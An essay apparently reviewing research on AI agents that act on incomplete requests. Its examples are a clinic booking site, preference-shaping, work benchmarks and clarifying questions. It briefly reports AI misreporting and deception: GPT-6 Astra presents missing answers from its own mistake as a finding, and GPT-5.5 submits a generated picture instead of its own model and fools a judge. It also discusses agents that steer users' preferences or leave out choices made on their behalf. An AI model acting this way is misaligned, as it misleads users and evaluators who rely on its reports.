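In Disney's *Fantasia*, Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to do his chores and falls asleep while it floods the room. Jo, De Simone and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment has a Fantasia Problem*, a position paper from MIT, see a similar problem in AI assistants that finish a job before the user has worked out what the job is. Their argument has four premises:

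1. People often start a task with abstract goals, which become concrete as they work on it.
2. AI assistants tend to treat a request as complete and make the remaining decisions themselves.
3. This skips the work through which users would have formed their goals, and can leave them worse off.
4. Existing methods don't solve the problem. Machine learning treats what the user wants as hidden but stable. Research on human-computer interaction treats it as constructed, but its tools are mostly for particular tasks.

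They conclude that developers should train AI systems to divide the thinking with users according to how developed the user's ideas are. For example, a system would ask questions if the user had only a vague idea for a story, and write a draft if the user had a full outline.

The word "often" in the first premise matters because some users know exactly what they want. Jo and colleagues themselves point out that the same maths problem could come from a student who needs to learn the method or an engineer who just needs the answer. Some evidence also suggests that people rarely reverse their preferences during a task. In *DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 75 people wrote a story, poem or essay with an AI, and only four of the conversations contained a genuine reversal of preference. But anyone who formed their preference from the first draft would have had no earlier preference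 to reverse.

The paper supports its second premise with research showing that models tend to go along with users' assumptions and produce polished answers to vague requests. But users don't have to treat a polished answer as final. If an agent can rebuild the clinic's page in a minute, a complete page may be the quickest draft. The problem is more serious when the agent has already sent an email or bought something. Learning to write better prompts wouldn't have helped the clinic's owner, who didn't know there was a decision to make about therapists.

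The third premise rests on three kinds of failure:

- **Premature execution:** the system carries out a request before the user has worked out what they want.
- **False satisfaction:** the result feels like a success at the time but works against the user's longer-term goals.
- **Anchoring:** an early result becomes the user's reference point, so they explore less. This is close to design fixation.

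All three seem plausible but are hard to measure. To score premature execution, the paper proposes multiplying how firmly the system committed to a particular result, how unclear the user was, and how much revision followed at each step, then adding up the results. If a vague request led to a day of corrections, the score would be high. But if the owner accepted the page without revisions, the score would be zero, even though Jo and colleagues consider settling for a poor result worse than revising it.

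Their anchoring score measures how closely the final result resembles the early ones, so it would also be high if the first draft was good. Their false-satisfaction score depends on a later fall in the user's satisfaction, which won't happen if the owner has grown to like the page. None of these scores can show whether the first draft suited the owner or changed what the owner wanted.

The fourth premise is too sweeping about machine learning. Kim and colleagues train models for users who haven't yet formed their intentions. Their simulated user might start by wanting a poem about "an animal" and be unable to ask for a cat until the model suggests something close enough. But they fix all of the simulated user's possible wishes in advance, and say that they model users discovering preferences rather than constructing them.

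Dutta, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Problem Solving Through Human–AI Preference-based Cooperation*, go further and propose that a human expert and an AI should build the objective together. Some machine learning researchers therefore work on constructed preferences, although the assumption of a hidden goal remains common. Jo and colleagues' trial of two trained models illustrates the problem but does not measure how common it is.

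Even if all four premises were true, they wouldn't show that users should do more of the thinking. The owner may be glad to let an agent decide how the confirmation email looks. Jo and colleagues accept that extra questions can be paternalistic, and they leave open how much effort a system should require from people who would prefer a quick answer.

### When an agent can change what people want

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) ask what an AI system should aim for if its actions can change what people want. They keep a reward that depends on θ, but θ can now change, including through the system's actions.

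In their main example, an AI system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want this and rates the first exposure at −100. It turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then rates each further exposure at +100. After three exposures the total is +100, so a system that adds up Bob's ratings as they come in will convert him. The paper compares eight possible aims, and these five show the difficulty:

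| Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | The system converts him because he will enjoy what follows |
| Bob's at the start | If he is already a conspiracy theorist, the system keeps him one, even if he starts to change his mind |
| Bob's at the end | The system can use any means that leave him satisfied |
| The judgement Bob would have reached without the system | The system gives up on helping him reach a better one |
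| Every judgement Bob could come to hold | The system may be unable to do anything |

Serving somebody's original wishes can also make them miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man longs to be a poet but would hate being one. An assistant that held him to his original ambition would keep him writing poetry even though he hated the life.

The last aim in the table allows the system to act only if every possible version of the person would find the result at least as good as the result of doing nothing. In Bob's case, only doing nothing meets that condition. Carroll and colleagues conclude that developers have to choose between this caution and deciding for themselves which influences are acceptable.

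No one can make that decision from the numbers alone. Good physiotherapy, in which a patient hates the exercises at first and later values them, would produce the same figures as the conspiracy theories.

Carroll and colleagues think that standard training on human feedback comes close to using Bob's judgement at the end, because people rate an answer after reading it. Tohidi and colleagues found that people tended to rate a design higher when they saw it alone than when they also saw alternatives. An agent trained to win the owner's approval might therefore learn to show only one layout, even if no one intended it to.

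### The owner who saw only one layout

Suppose the agent shows the clinic's owner a booking page without a menu of therapists and never mentions that it could have included one. The owner approves the page and still likes it six months later, saying that sharing patients out keeps the therapists' workloads fair. Suppose also that the owner would have been just as happy if shown only a page with a menu, and would have said that patients do better with someone they trust. Did the agent get it right?

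One test is whether the owner approves on reflection. Economists and lawyers have argued over a similar test for "nudges", which steer people by how a choice is presented, without removing any options. A nudge should leave people better off as judged by themselves. Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, accepts that this test doesn't give a single answer when the nudge itself produces the preference, or when people would be content with either outcome. Sugden (2017), in a reply also called *Better off, as judged by themselves*, objects that Sunstein and Richard Thaler's book *Nudge* switches between two interpretations of the test.

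For the clinic, it matters a great deal when the owner judges the page. The owner has no opinion about menus before seeing a page, and would approve either page afterwards. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, find the same difficulty in life-changing decisions, where people might be happy whichever way they choose. Approval on reflection would still rule out a page that the owner came to regret, and it would be a stricter test if the owner had to look at both pages, with their waiting times, first.

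Another test is whether the owner would make the same choice after a different first draft. Goldin (2015), in *Which Way To Nudge?*, similarly distinguishes people whose choices change with a nudge from those whose choices don't. The owner would probably pick the calm page whichever layout came first, which is good evidence of a tacit requirement. The choice about the menu depends on the first draft, so it was an unformed preference, and the owner's approval is weak evidence of which page is better.

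The developer can't run this test properly on one owner, because the owner can't forget the first page. Showing the other version later would help, but by then the owner is used to the first. The developer could show different first drafts to several clinic owners, though this would reveal only how much the order matters to owners in general. A stable answer can also mislead. Someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will give consistent ratings even if the researcher meant "emotionally supportive".

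The developer can also test whether the agent deceived the owner. In the narrow sense it didn't, since everything on the page was true. The agent would fail a stricter test that required it to disclose the choices it made on the owner's behalf. It could have passed by adding one sentence: "I left out a menu of therapists, which means shorter waits but no choice of therapist."

Dutta and colleagues suggest requiring an agent to announce any change to the objective, and having a separate monitoring agent alert the user to changes it didn't announce clearly. They also suggest that the user's preferences should prevail in a conflict, but that doesn't help if the agent has already shaped those preferences. Honesty doesn't remove all influence either, because the owner may still favour whichever page they saw first. But the developer can check disclosure with a single owner and a single draft,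 which isn't possible for stability.

Carroll and colleagues' cautious standard is less discouraging here than it was for Bob. An owner who likes the menu and an owner who doesn't would presumably both prefer either website to having no online booking, so the agent can go ahead, but the standard doesn't determine which website it should build.

If the owner would be equally content with either page, the developer can consider how each would affect patients, who also have preferences but haven't seen either draft. A new patient in pain may use the menu to pick the most popular therapist and then wait nine days. If there is no menu, someone halfway through treatment may have to start again with a different therapist.

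## What one-shot AI generation loses

The agent that never mentioned a menu of therapists made a choice that the owner might have wanted to make. An agent that builds the whole website from the owner's first sentence will make dozens of such choices. The argument against working this way has four premises:

1. Requests leave out requirements that the finished work has to meet.
2. Questions, drafts, critiques and meetings bring many of these requirements out.
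3. One-shot generation removes those steps.
4. The system can't make up for the missing steps by guessing well or by finding things out alone.

If all four premises are true, one-shot results will miss requirements that the steps would have found. The fourth premise is necessary because a result based on a good guess meets a requirement as well as one based on the owner's answer.

### Testing the premises

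The first premise is well supported, although nobody has measured how much a typical request omits, and some requests omit very little that matters. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) describes asking Claude Fable 5.2 for the most impressive thing he could share with readers of his newsletter about using AI. The model made a video in one attempt, without feedback, and he judged it to be at the level of a human expert. But Mollick wanted to be surprised, so almost anything clever would have met his request. The clinic's site, by contrast, has to fit existing phone calls, records and staff.

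Observation supports the second premise better than experiments do. In Ferrari and colleagues' interviews and in the crematorium meetings, people mentioned things that no brief contained. But the teams in Rueda and colleagues' experiment missed about a third of the client's requirements on average, so one-shot generation should be compared with an ordinary process that also misses requirements.

The third premise is true of exchanges with people, but an agent working alone can still open the clinic's files, run the site on last month's appointments and criticise its own draft. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple case from OpenAI's tests of AI on professional work. More than half of the PDFs that GPT-5 produced contained stray black squares. The team added general instructions to turn each document into images and inspect them before handing it over. The squares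 disappeared without a client having to complain about them, and graders preferred the model's work 5 percentage points more often.

The fourth premise is the weakest, and it holds much better for some requirements than for others. Nobody wants black squares in a PDF, and most clinics get calls from people in pain, so a model that knows enough about documents and clinics can meet those requirements unprompted. Better models should meet more requirements of this kind. But however much an agent knows in general, it has to look at this clinic's records to find out that they count missed appointments as attended. It also can't work out by itself which refund rule the receptionists will agree to, because they haven't agreed to one yet.

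### A calculation with invented numbers

Small uncertainties add up quickly. Suppose the agent sees only the owner's opening request and has these chances of getting each of the clinic's five requirements right. The numbers are invented.

- **Unspoken:** it leaves room for urgent patients (0.8).
- **Tacit:** the page feels calm to the owner (0.6).
- **Unformed:** it handles the choice of therapist as the owner would after seeing the options (0.5).
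- **Undiscovered:** its reminders don't depend on the faulty attendance records, perhaps because it happens to remind everyone (0.3).
- **Contested:** it sets a refund rule that both the owner and the receptionists accept (0.5).

If the guesses are independent, the chance that all five are right is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.036, or 3.6%. Now suppose the agent adds one step at a time, and each step works perfectly on the requirements it suits:

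| What the agent does | Chance that all five are right | Average number right |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses everything | 3.6% | 2.7 |
| Also asks the owner questions | 4.5% | 2.9 |
| Also has the owner review drafts | 15% | 3.8 |
| Also reads the clinic's records | 50% | 4.5 |
| Also holds a meeting | 100% | 5 |

Perfect questioning adds so little because the owner can tell the agent only about the urgent patients, which the agent would probably have guessed anyway. In practice, a good question might also prompt the owner to think about therapists, so the table is too strict about which requirements each step uncovers.

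The meeting doubles the chance wherever it comes, and its effect looks largest only because it comes last. If it came first, it would raise the chance from 3.6% to just 7.2%. Reading the records more than triples the chance and doesn't require the agent to talk to anyone. An agent that only read the records would reach 12% and still be working from a single request.

The other assumptions matter too. Real steps miss some wrong guesses, and if each caught only nine in ten of those it was suited to, the final figure would be 79% instead of 100%. The guesses may also be related, since an agent that understands clinics well could do better on all of them. The chance of getting everything right could then be as high as 30%, the chance for the hardest guess alone. And if the owner would be equally happy with or without a menu of therapists, the third guess can't be wrong, and the starting figure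 doubles to 7.2%.

Requiring the agent to get all five right is also a harsh standard. On average it gets more than half right without asking anything, and the owner may be glad to launch a site with four. Whether that is acceptable depends on which one is missing. A slightly cold confirmation page is a nuisance, but a site that turns away people in acute pain because the diary is full is worse than the telephone.

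Better guessing would help a lot. An agent with a 0.9 chance of guessing each item correctly would get all five right 59% of the time. Whether one-shot generation fails therefore depends on how good the guesses are, and only evidence from real tasks can show that.

### Tests that start from a complete brief

GDPval is one of the largest tests of AI on professional work. It contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, written by people with an average of 14 years' experience. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a finished human-made product such as a spreadsheet or slide deck. Other professionals compare this product with the AI's, with neither labeled. In the 2025 results, the best model matched or beat the professional 47.6% of the time.

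The best score on GDPval had reached 74% by February 2026, according to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review for the research organisation Epoch AI. On this evidence, one-shot generation works well for many tasks that take a professional about a day. But GDPval puts the full context of each task into the prompt and leaves out tasks that involve communication between people or extensive tacit knowledge, so it mostly measures how well a model does once somebody has worked out what to ask for.

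Patwardhan and colleagues also cut the prompts to 42% of their original length on average, removing details such as where to find particular data in the files, how to approach the problem and what format the result should have. GPT-5 did worse with these shorter prompts, and struggled in particular to work out the missing context.

This is the most direct evidence that missing instructions harm one-shot work, but it covers only unspoken requirements, meaning details that the experts who wrote the prompts knew and had already written down. The experiment didn't include choices that nobody had made or faults that nobody had found. It also didn't give professionals the short prompts, so it can't show whether they would have coped better, or how much being able to ask a question would have helped them. The model it tested, GPT-5, is also several generations old.

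An AI model can produce a poor result even when the prompt states the requirements. Claude, Gemini and Grok lost to the professionals most often because they failed to follow instructions in the prompt, a problem that a meeting with the client would not have fixed.

Epoch AI has since tried models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee. Epoch would still have had to revise or reject every result, much as a clinic site that meets three of its five requirements may not be ready to open.

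The models did better on clearly defined tasks than on those that required judgement or picking up a pattern from examples. Given many examples of Epoch's graphic style, Fable 5.1 drew a cluttered chart, while a staff designer drew a simple one. The model missed what the examples had in common, and that shared style resembles a tacit requirement. In another task, GPT-6 Astra set a limit too low in an experiment, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a finding about the models it was testing. An agent could misread the clinic's attendance records in the same way and conclude that the patients are punctual.

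Some tasks don't need several rounds. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. Newer models still fall short on the harder tasks. A follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), found that none of six models met Epoch's standard for employees.

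### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika, 2025) tests whether agents can complete commissioned projects from start to finish. It has 240 projects from the freelance platform Upwork that clients paid for, including product design, architecture, animation and web applications. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with what the freelancer delivered, and the score is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good.

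The best score has risen very quickly:

| Date | Best agent | Score |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 4% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The July figure comes from the newsletter Import AI (2026). It covers 218 of the 240 projects, because US export controls interrupted the test. Counting all the missing projects as failures would lower it to 14.6%, according to *AI打工大排行* (2026) from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 15.8%. The November figure comes from Anthropic's own comparisons, as reported in Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5 had 21.25% and GPT-6 Astra 20.83% on the ranking kept by Scale Labs, which developed the test with the Center.

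A one-shot agent can therefore now match a paid freelancer on a good share of these projects, which almost none could do a year earlier. Many of the early failures came from a lack of skill, so the 2.5% didn't prove that agents need a client's guidance as they work. One project was to make a new 3D model of a client's engagement ring with a differently cut stone. Fable 5's ring was much better than those of earlier models, but the prongs that hold the stone were crude. The client was unlikely to ask for well-made prongs, but a more skilled model would make them anyway.

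The agents were also better equipped by July. Each had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs, and a critic. The critic was a second agent that opened the files, compared them with the brief as a demanding client might, and sent the work back until it approved the work or the money ran out. The Center for AI Safety found that the critic improved results, but gives no figure for how much. This suggests that critique is useful even when it doesn't come from a client. It also weakens the third premise, because the agents now had their own version of one of the missing steps.

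That version has limits. The same team built an automated judge to decide whether a client would accept the work, and adjusted it until it agreed with human evaluators about earlier models. It then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while the humans accepted 6.25%. In one case, GPT-5.5 had submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator instead of rendering its own crude 3D model. Anyone who opened the model could have seen this, but the judge couldn't reliably operate the software. A critic of this kind can check work against the brief, but it has no information about requirements the brief leaves out, such as the fact that the clinic's owner finds a countdown banner upsetting.

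### Briefs written with hindsight

Brand and Burnham point out that these tests give an agent a single prompt and grade a single set of results, whereas people at work often go back and forth to set goals, specify requirements and give feedback. Leaving out this exchange affects the prompts as well as the agents, because both tests take their prompts from finished work.

In the Remote Labor Index, the prompt comes from the client's original brief. Freelancers assembled the projects, and reviewers checked that the instructions and materials were complete. GDPval's experts based their tasks on real work products, and each task went through an average of five human reviews, with revisions between them. These checks are sensible because a test that left out vital information would be unfair. But a person who completes a brief after the project is finished can draw on what came up during the work.

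Suppose the clinic's developer writes up the finished project as a test for AI. A tidy brief might read:

*Build a booking site with a pale background and one question per page. Hold back two gaps each morning for urgent patients and release them at eleven. Give new patients the first free appointment, and let patients in the middle of treatment choose their therapist. Correct the attendance records before using them for reminders. Charge for cancellations after eight on the morning of the appointment, unless somebody else takes the slot.*

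A capable agent could probably build this in one go. The developer might then conclude that the interviews, drafts and meeting were unnecessary, even though almost every sentence came from one of them.

How much of this happened in the two tests is unknown. Some of the freelancers' briefs may have been complete from the start, and completing others may have meant only attaching a missing photograph. The five reviews in GDPval also served other purposes, such as making the tasks representative. But experienced professionals often revised their own requests, which fits the first premise.

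The Remote Labor Index's grading can also miss whether work suits the particular client. Its evaluators take the perspective of a "reasonable client", according to Brand and Burnham, which keeps the grading consistent. A reasonable client would accept any clean and professional booking page, but the clinic's owner accepted one out of three. An agent could therefore pass with work that the actual client would have sent back, or fail with work that the client would have liked.

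High scores on these tests are good evidence that agents can build what they are asked for, but poor evidence that they can find out what a client needs. A better experiment would give one group of agents the client's first message and another group the final brief, then ask the original client to judge both results. The difference would roughly measure how much the design process contributed.

### Users who go on revising

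One objection is that hardly anybody works in one shot. Users ask for changes, so the first result is only a draft and the third premise is false.

*Using LLMs in Software Design* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 291 ChatGPT conversations that developers had shared on GitHub. The 376 design tasks in them took a median of five rounds each. About 15% took a single round, and a third took more than ten. Questions about a system's overall architecture took a median of 11 rounds, and none took only one, while almost half of the questions about standard design patterns took a single round.

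These developers chose to share their conversations, and people may be more likely to share a long, interesting exchange than a quick answer. The conversations date from May 2023 to January 2025, when models were much weaker than today's. Almost a third of the tasks began with a request for knowledge, such as an explanation of a design pattern, and a follow-up to such a request is not a response to a draft.

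More recent data from everyday work suggest that users often don't iterate. *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows* (Slinko, Golubev and Titov, 2026) analysed 4,782 sessions in which software engineers used a coding agent inside JetBrains programming tools. Users sent only one message in 50.9% of the sessions and at least three in 33%, so they iterated in at most half. Some of the single messages must have been small jobs that needed no reply. The data can't show how many users were satisfied, gave up, or accepted something they would later regret.

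More messages don't automatically produce better work. Slinko and colleagues took 700 programming tasks and split each detailed request into as many as three messages, which the agent received one after another. This roughly doubled the cost without consistently changing the success rate. But the split requests contained exactly the same requirements as the originals, and the messages were fixed in advance, so no user could react to what the agent had built. The experiment therefore didn't test whether a conversation can fill gaps in a brief.

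Discovering requirements through revision can also be unpleasant. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe a "clarification spiral" in which a coding agent starts building on wrong assumptions, the user rejects the result and explains more, and the next version contains new misunderstandings. They argue that researchers should judge agents partly by how well they establish what the user means, which a single pass-or-fail score does not show.

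Even a patient owner can correct only what they notice. Several rounds with the clinic's agent would probably produce the calm page but probably wouldn't reveal the missing menu or the faulty records, and the receptionists aren't in the conversation. In the toy calculation, an owner who answered every question and reviewed every draft perfectly would still leave the agent at 15%. A finished first version may also cause the anchoring and false satisfaction that Jo and colleagues describe.

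The objection shows that AI users get some chance to discover what they want, but not that they get the same chances as a client whose developer asks questions, compares drafts and invites the receptionists.

### The cost of trying again

The second objection is that generating another version may be cheaper than an hour of questions. Building the clinic's site five times would be too expensive with a human developer but not with an agent, so if the first version is wrong, the owner can throw it away and generate another.

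Patwardhan and colleagues provide figures for testing this. On GDPval's 220 public tasks, professionals took an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a model's version. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes to produce a version, and graders preferred it to the professional's 39% of the time. Suppose a professional keeps generating and reviewing versions until one is better than their own work would have been.

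1. Each attempt takes 4.5 + 109 = 113.5 minutes.
2. With a 39% chance of success each time, the average number of attempts is 1 ÷ 0.39, or about 2.6.
3. The average total is 113.5 ÷ 0.39, or about 291 minutes.
4. Doing the work by hand takes 404 minutes, so this method is 404 ÷ 291, or about 1.39 times as fast.

That is a useful saving, but far less than the factor of 90 obtained by comparing only the time to do the work with the time to generate it. Reviewing takes up 96% of each attempt, so even instantaneous generation would raise the factor only to about 1.45. Brooks's arithmetic applies here too, because faster generation does not shorten review.

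Now suppose the professional explains what was wrong with the first version, and this raises the chance of success on every later attempt to 70%. That figure is an assumption, not a measurement. The first attempt still fails 61% of the time, and each failure then leads to an average of 1 ÷ 0.7 further attempts:

113.5 × (1 + 0.61 ÷ 0.7) ≈ 212 minutes

The factor is now 404 ÷ 212, or about 1.9. Critique saves 79 minutes per task compared with blind repetition. This assumes that explaining the fault takes no longer than finding it, but the professional could spend up to 90 extra minutes on each rejected version before critique lost its advantage.

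Patwardhan and colleagues say their model understates AI's benefits, because a real user would adjust the prompt after a failure and get quicker at reviewing. Their threshold is also strict, since other experts most often judged the losing versions usable but weaker than the professional's. But the model leaves out the cost of serious mistakes, and experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing versions as catastrophic.

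Better models reduce the need for critique on tasks like these. By February 2026, graders preferred GPT-5.2 Pro's version to the professional's 60% of the time. If the other time estimates stayed the same, retrying without critique would cut the time by a factor of about 2.1, more than GPT-5 would with critique. For a well-specified task, waiting for the next model could help as much as learning to give good feedback.

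For a request with gaps, though, the calculation is wrong to assume that every attempt has the same, independent chance of success. An average of 39% could mean that each task succeeds 39% of the time. It could also mean that 39% of tasks always succeed and the rest never do, in which case retrying a failed task would never help. Real tasks lie somewhere in between, and missing information moves them towards the second case. If the request to the clinic's agent doesn't mention that mornings need gaps, and the agent doesn't guess it, ten new versions may differ in colour scheme but still leave no gaps in the morning.

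The calculation also assumes that the reviewer can tell a good version from a bad one. GDPval's graders had a complete request and a professional's work to compare against, but the clinic's owner has neither. The owner would approve the first site that looked calm and took bookings, whatever its reminders did, and wouldn't consider generating another version.

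## Agents that ask clarifying questions

When retrying fails because the agent doesn't know about the clinic's urgent patients, asking the owner a single question might be enough. A clarifying question is a question an agent asks its user about what the task requires. Each question takes some of the user's time, so the agent needs a way to decide which are worth asking.

### What a question is worth

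The value of information is how much someone can expect a decision to improve if they learn a fact before making it. For a clarifying question, it depends on the chance p that the agent's default choice is right, the loss L from a mistake, the chance q that the user's answer corrects a wrong default, and the burden c of asking.

1. If the agent doesn't ask, it makes a mistake with chance 1 − p, which costs (1 − p)L on average.
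2. If it asks, a mistake survives only when the default is wrong and the answer fails to correct it. This costs (1 − p)(1 − q)L on average.
3. The difference is q(1 − p)L, so the question is worth q(1 − p)L − c.

Suppose each mistake would take up 300 minutes of somebody's time at the clinic. The chances in this table are invented, and the values leave out the time it takes to ask.

| What the agent does | p | q | Value in minutes |
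|---|---|---|---|
| Asks whether mornings need gaps (unspoken) | 0.8 | 1 | 60 |
| Asks whether patients should choose their therapist (unformed) | 0.5 | 0.2 | 30 |
| Shows the owner a form with and without the menu (unformed) | 0.5 | 0.9 | 135 |
| Asks whether the attendance records are right (undiscovered) | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |

Asking about mornings is worth twice as much as asking about therapists because the owner knows the answer about mornings, even though the agent is more likely to be wrong about therapists. A draft takes longer than a question, but here the agent could spend up to 105 extra minutes on a draft before asking became the better choice. Asking about the records is worth nothing because the owner would sincerely say they are fine.

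When a question takes five minutes and the owner knows the answer, an agent should ask if a wrong guess would waste 300 minutes, unless it is more than 98% sure. If a wrong guess would take only ten minutes to fix, the agent should guess whenever it is at least 50% sure. Faster agents can therefore ask less about wording and layout, which they can redo in a minute. But faster coding can't undo harm that a mistake has already done, such as when a patient in acute pain finds no morning appointments left.

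The agent has to estimate p itself. If it is 99% sure about the mornings when the true chance is 80%, it will value the question at three minutes instead of 60 and probably won't ask. The formula also holds only if an answer never makes things worse. If the owner's first reaction to the question about therapists leads the agent to drop a correct default one time in five, the expected loss is 0.2 × 0.5 × 300 = 30 minutes, which cancels the whole value of the question.

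### Choosing a question by information gain

An agent with several possible questions could start with the one that narrows the possibilities most. *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (Kobalczyk, Astorga et al., 2025) measures this by "information gain", which is how much an answer is expected to reduce uncertainty. If eight solutions are equally likely, the uncertainty is log₂ 8 = 3 bits.

- A yes-or-no question that splits them four and four leaves four solutions whatever the answer, or 2 bits of uncertainty. The gain is 1 bit.
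- A question that splits them seven and one has a one-in-eight chance of settling everything. Otherwise it leaves seven solutions, or 2.81 bits. The average left over is 7/8 × 2.81 = 2.46 bits, so the gain is only 0.54.

A question with more possible answers can gain more. In the extreme, the agent could list all eight solutions and ask which one the user wants, but the user would then have to study all eight. Kobalczyk and colleagues prefer questions with few answers that split the solutions evenly. Their method has five steps:

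1. The model writes several solutions that fit the request. For a program that searches a list, one might return an item's position and another just whether the item is there.
2. It writes several candidate questions.
3. It works out what the answer to each question would be for each solution.
4. It scores each question by its information gain minus the cost of getting an answer.
5. It asks the question with the highest score, adds the answer to the request and starts again.

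This method is based on the idea that models may be better at writing solutions than at judging questions directly. Kobalczyk and colleagues found that it narrowed the possibilities better than having the model reason only about the questions, both in a game of twenty questions and in coding tasks.

However, information gain doesn't measure how much an answer matters. If half of the eight candidate sites have blue buttons and half have green ones, asking about the colour gains one bit. If only one of the eight leaves gaps in the morning, asking about gaps gains 0.54 bits, even though gaps matter far more to the clinic. If none of them leaves gaps, the question gains nothing. The method also assumes that the user answers truthfully. Kobalczyk and colleagues treat "I don't know" as random noise and leave it out, but it may be the most honest answer from a user who hasn't formed a preference.

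### Asking too little and asking too much

In practice, agents make both mistakes. In *Turning Intent into Specifications*, Wang, Han and colleagues present SpecBench, a test with 50 software projects and 48 personas, which are invented users with traits such as technical experience. For each project, a language model playing one of these users answers 80 multiple-choice design questions, such as how a storage service should recover deleted files. The agent then reads a summary of the user's past conversations, asks up to ten questions of its own and predicts the 80 answers.

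In 17% of runs, Google's Gemini CLI stopped asking questions before it reached the limit, although it was instructed to stop early only if it was confident about every answer. Being able to ask ten questions improved its score in 61% of cases, compared with 80% for Claude Code. Claude Code and Cursor nearly always used all their questions, which makes sense with 80 answers to predict. They also tended to use them all when writing a specification, where the later questions added little.

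Wang and colleagues' own agent, Buddy, tries to ask only about what it can't infer. It lists the main design choices, with four options for each, and puts them to three simulated users. One has a full profile of the real user, one has 80% of the profile and one has none. If all three confidently pick the same option, Buddy adopts it; otherwise, it asks the real user. Buddy's specifications averaged 4.28 out of five, barely above Claude Code's 4.24, but it asked fewer questions. Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6, so the reduction in questions came from the procedure.

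However, the three simulated users may agree because they share a model, not because the real user would agree. Buddy also avoids creating design choices for features that the user's proposal doesn't mention, to stop projects from growing. At the clinic, it might ask several good questions about the booking form but none about the people who phone in pain.

### Gaps an agent has to notice

SpecBench gives agents the list of design choices and has them predict the user's answers. In most real work, an agent has to notice for itself that something is missing. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 300 programming and database tasks. People had removed three to five important facts from each task or made them unclear. For example, one task asks for the number of "quick pit stops" in motor races without giving a time limit for "quick". The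 agent could question a simulated colleague, which supplied the missing fact if the question was about one of the gaps and otherwise replied "irrelevant question".

With complete information, four leading models solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks and 67% to 85% of the software tasks in at least one of three attempts. When they had to work out what to ask, they solved 5% to 39% of the database tasks and 1% to 9% of the software tasks.

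The drop is steep partly because an agent had to fill every gap in a task to succeed. The best model on the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6, filled 61% of the gaps. If it had an independent 61% chance of filling each gap, it would fill all four gaps in a task on only about 14% of attempts. Trinh and colleagues also kept only tasks that models could almost never solve by guessing. The results therefore show how agents perform when they have to ask, but not how often real work requires them to.

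Trinh and colleagues discourage agents from asking about everything by scoring them on both precision (the share of questions that address a gap) and recall (the share of gaps filled). The combined score is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). An agent that asked 50 questions and filled four of five gaps would have a recall of 80% but a precision of 8%, for a combined score of 14.5%.

OpenAI's models rarely detected that information was missing, and they continued with wrong assumptions. Claude sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck, then submitted an answer anyway. These agents can ask the user questions, through a built-in tool in Claude Code and interactive modes in Codex and Cursor.

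### Missing constraints

Newer models also struggle, and the kind of information missing from the request makes a big difference. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-BENCH*, ran five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, on 48 tasks. Each task came in a complete version and in six others whose goal, context or constraints were ambiguous or missing. Each model worked in four different harnesses, which are the programs that connect a model to its tools and manage its work. These are the average results over 20 combinations of model and harness, leaving aside the ambiguous versions:

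| What the request left out | Finished the task | Kept to the constraints | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| The goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context, such as which data to use | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints, such as which data is off limits | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

An agent that isn't told the goal usually fails to finish, so its user can see that something went wrong. When an agent isn't told the constraints, it finishes as often as ever but breaks them. A booking site that fills the clinic's mornings would also appear to work perfectly. The study didn't include people, who might also break a rule they hadn't been told about.

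Agents asked a question in only 9% to 11% of the runs with incomplete requests under three of the harnesses, and in 27% under the fourth, NullClaw. The harness affected this rate more than the model did. Developers can therefore change how often an agent asks without training a new model.

Because nobody answered the agents' questions, Huang and colleagues estimated the benefit of an answer. They replaced the result of each run that included a question with the same agent's average result on the complete request. On this estimate, answers would raise success from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from zero to 3.2% when the constraints were missing. These figures may be optimistic, because Huang and colleagues assumed that one question would recover everything the request had left out. The agents rarely asked about constraints, presumably because nothing in the work indicated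 that their defaults were wrong.

### Asking early and asking late

An agent that asks all its questions before it starts can miss gaps that aren't visible yet. When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 only the description of each database task, it filled 11% of the gaps, compared with 61% when it could also explore the database. But an agent that explores for too long may do a lot of work based on a wrong assumption.

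Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured the cost of delay. They took 84 task versions that each lacked some important information and supplied it when the agent was 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the way through a typical run. The agents couldn't ask for it, so the experiment isolated the effect of timing. These are the shares of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts when the missing information was the goal:

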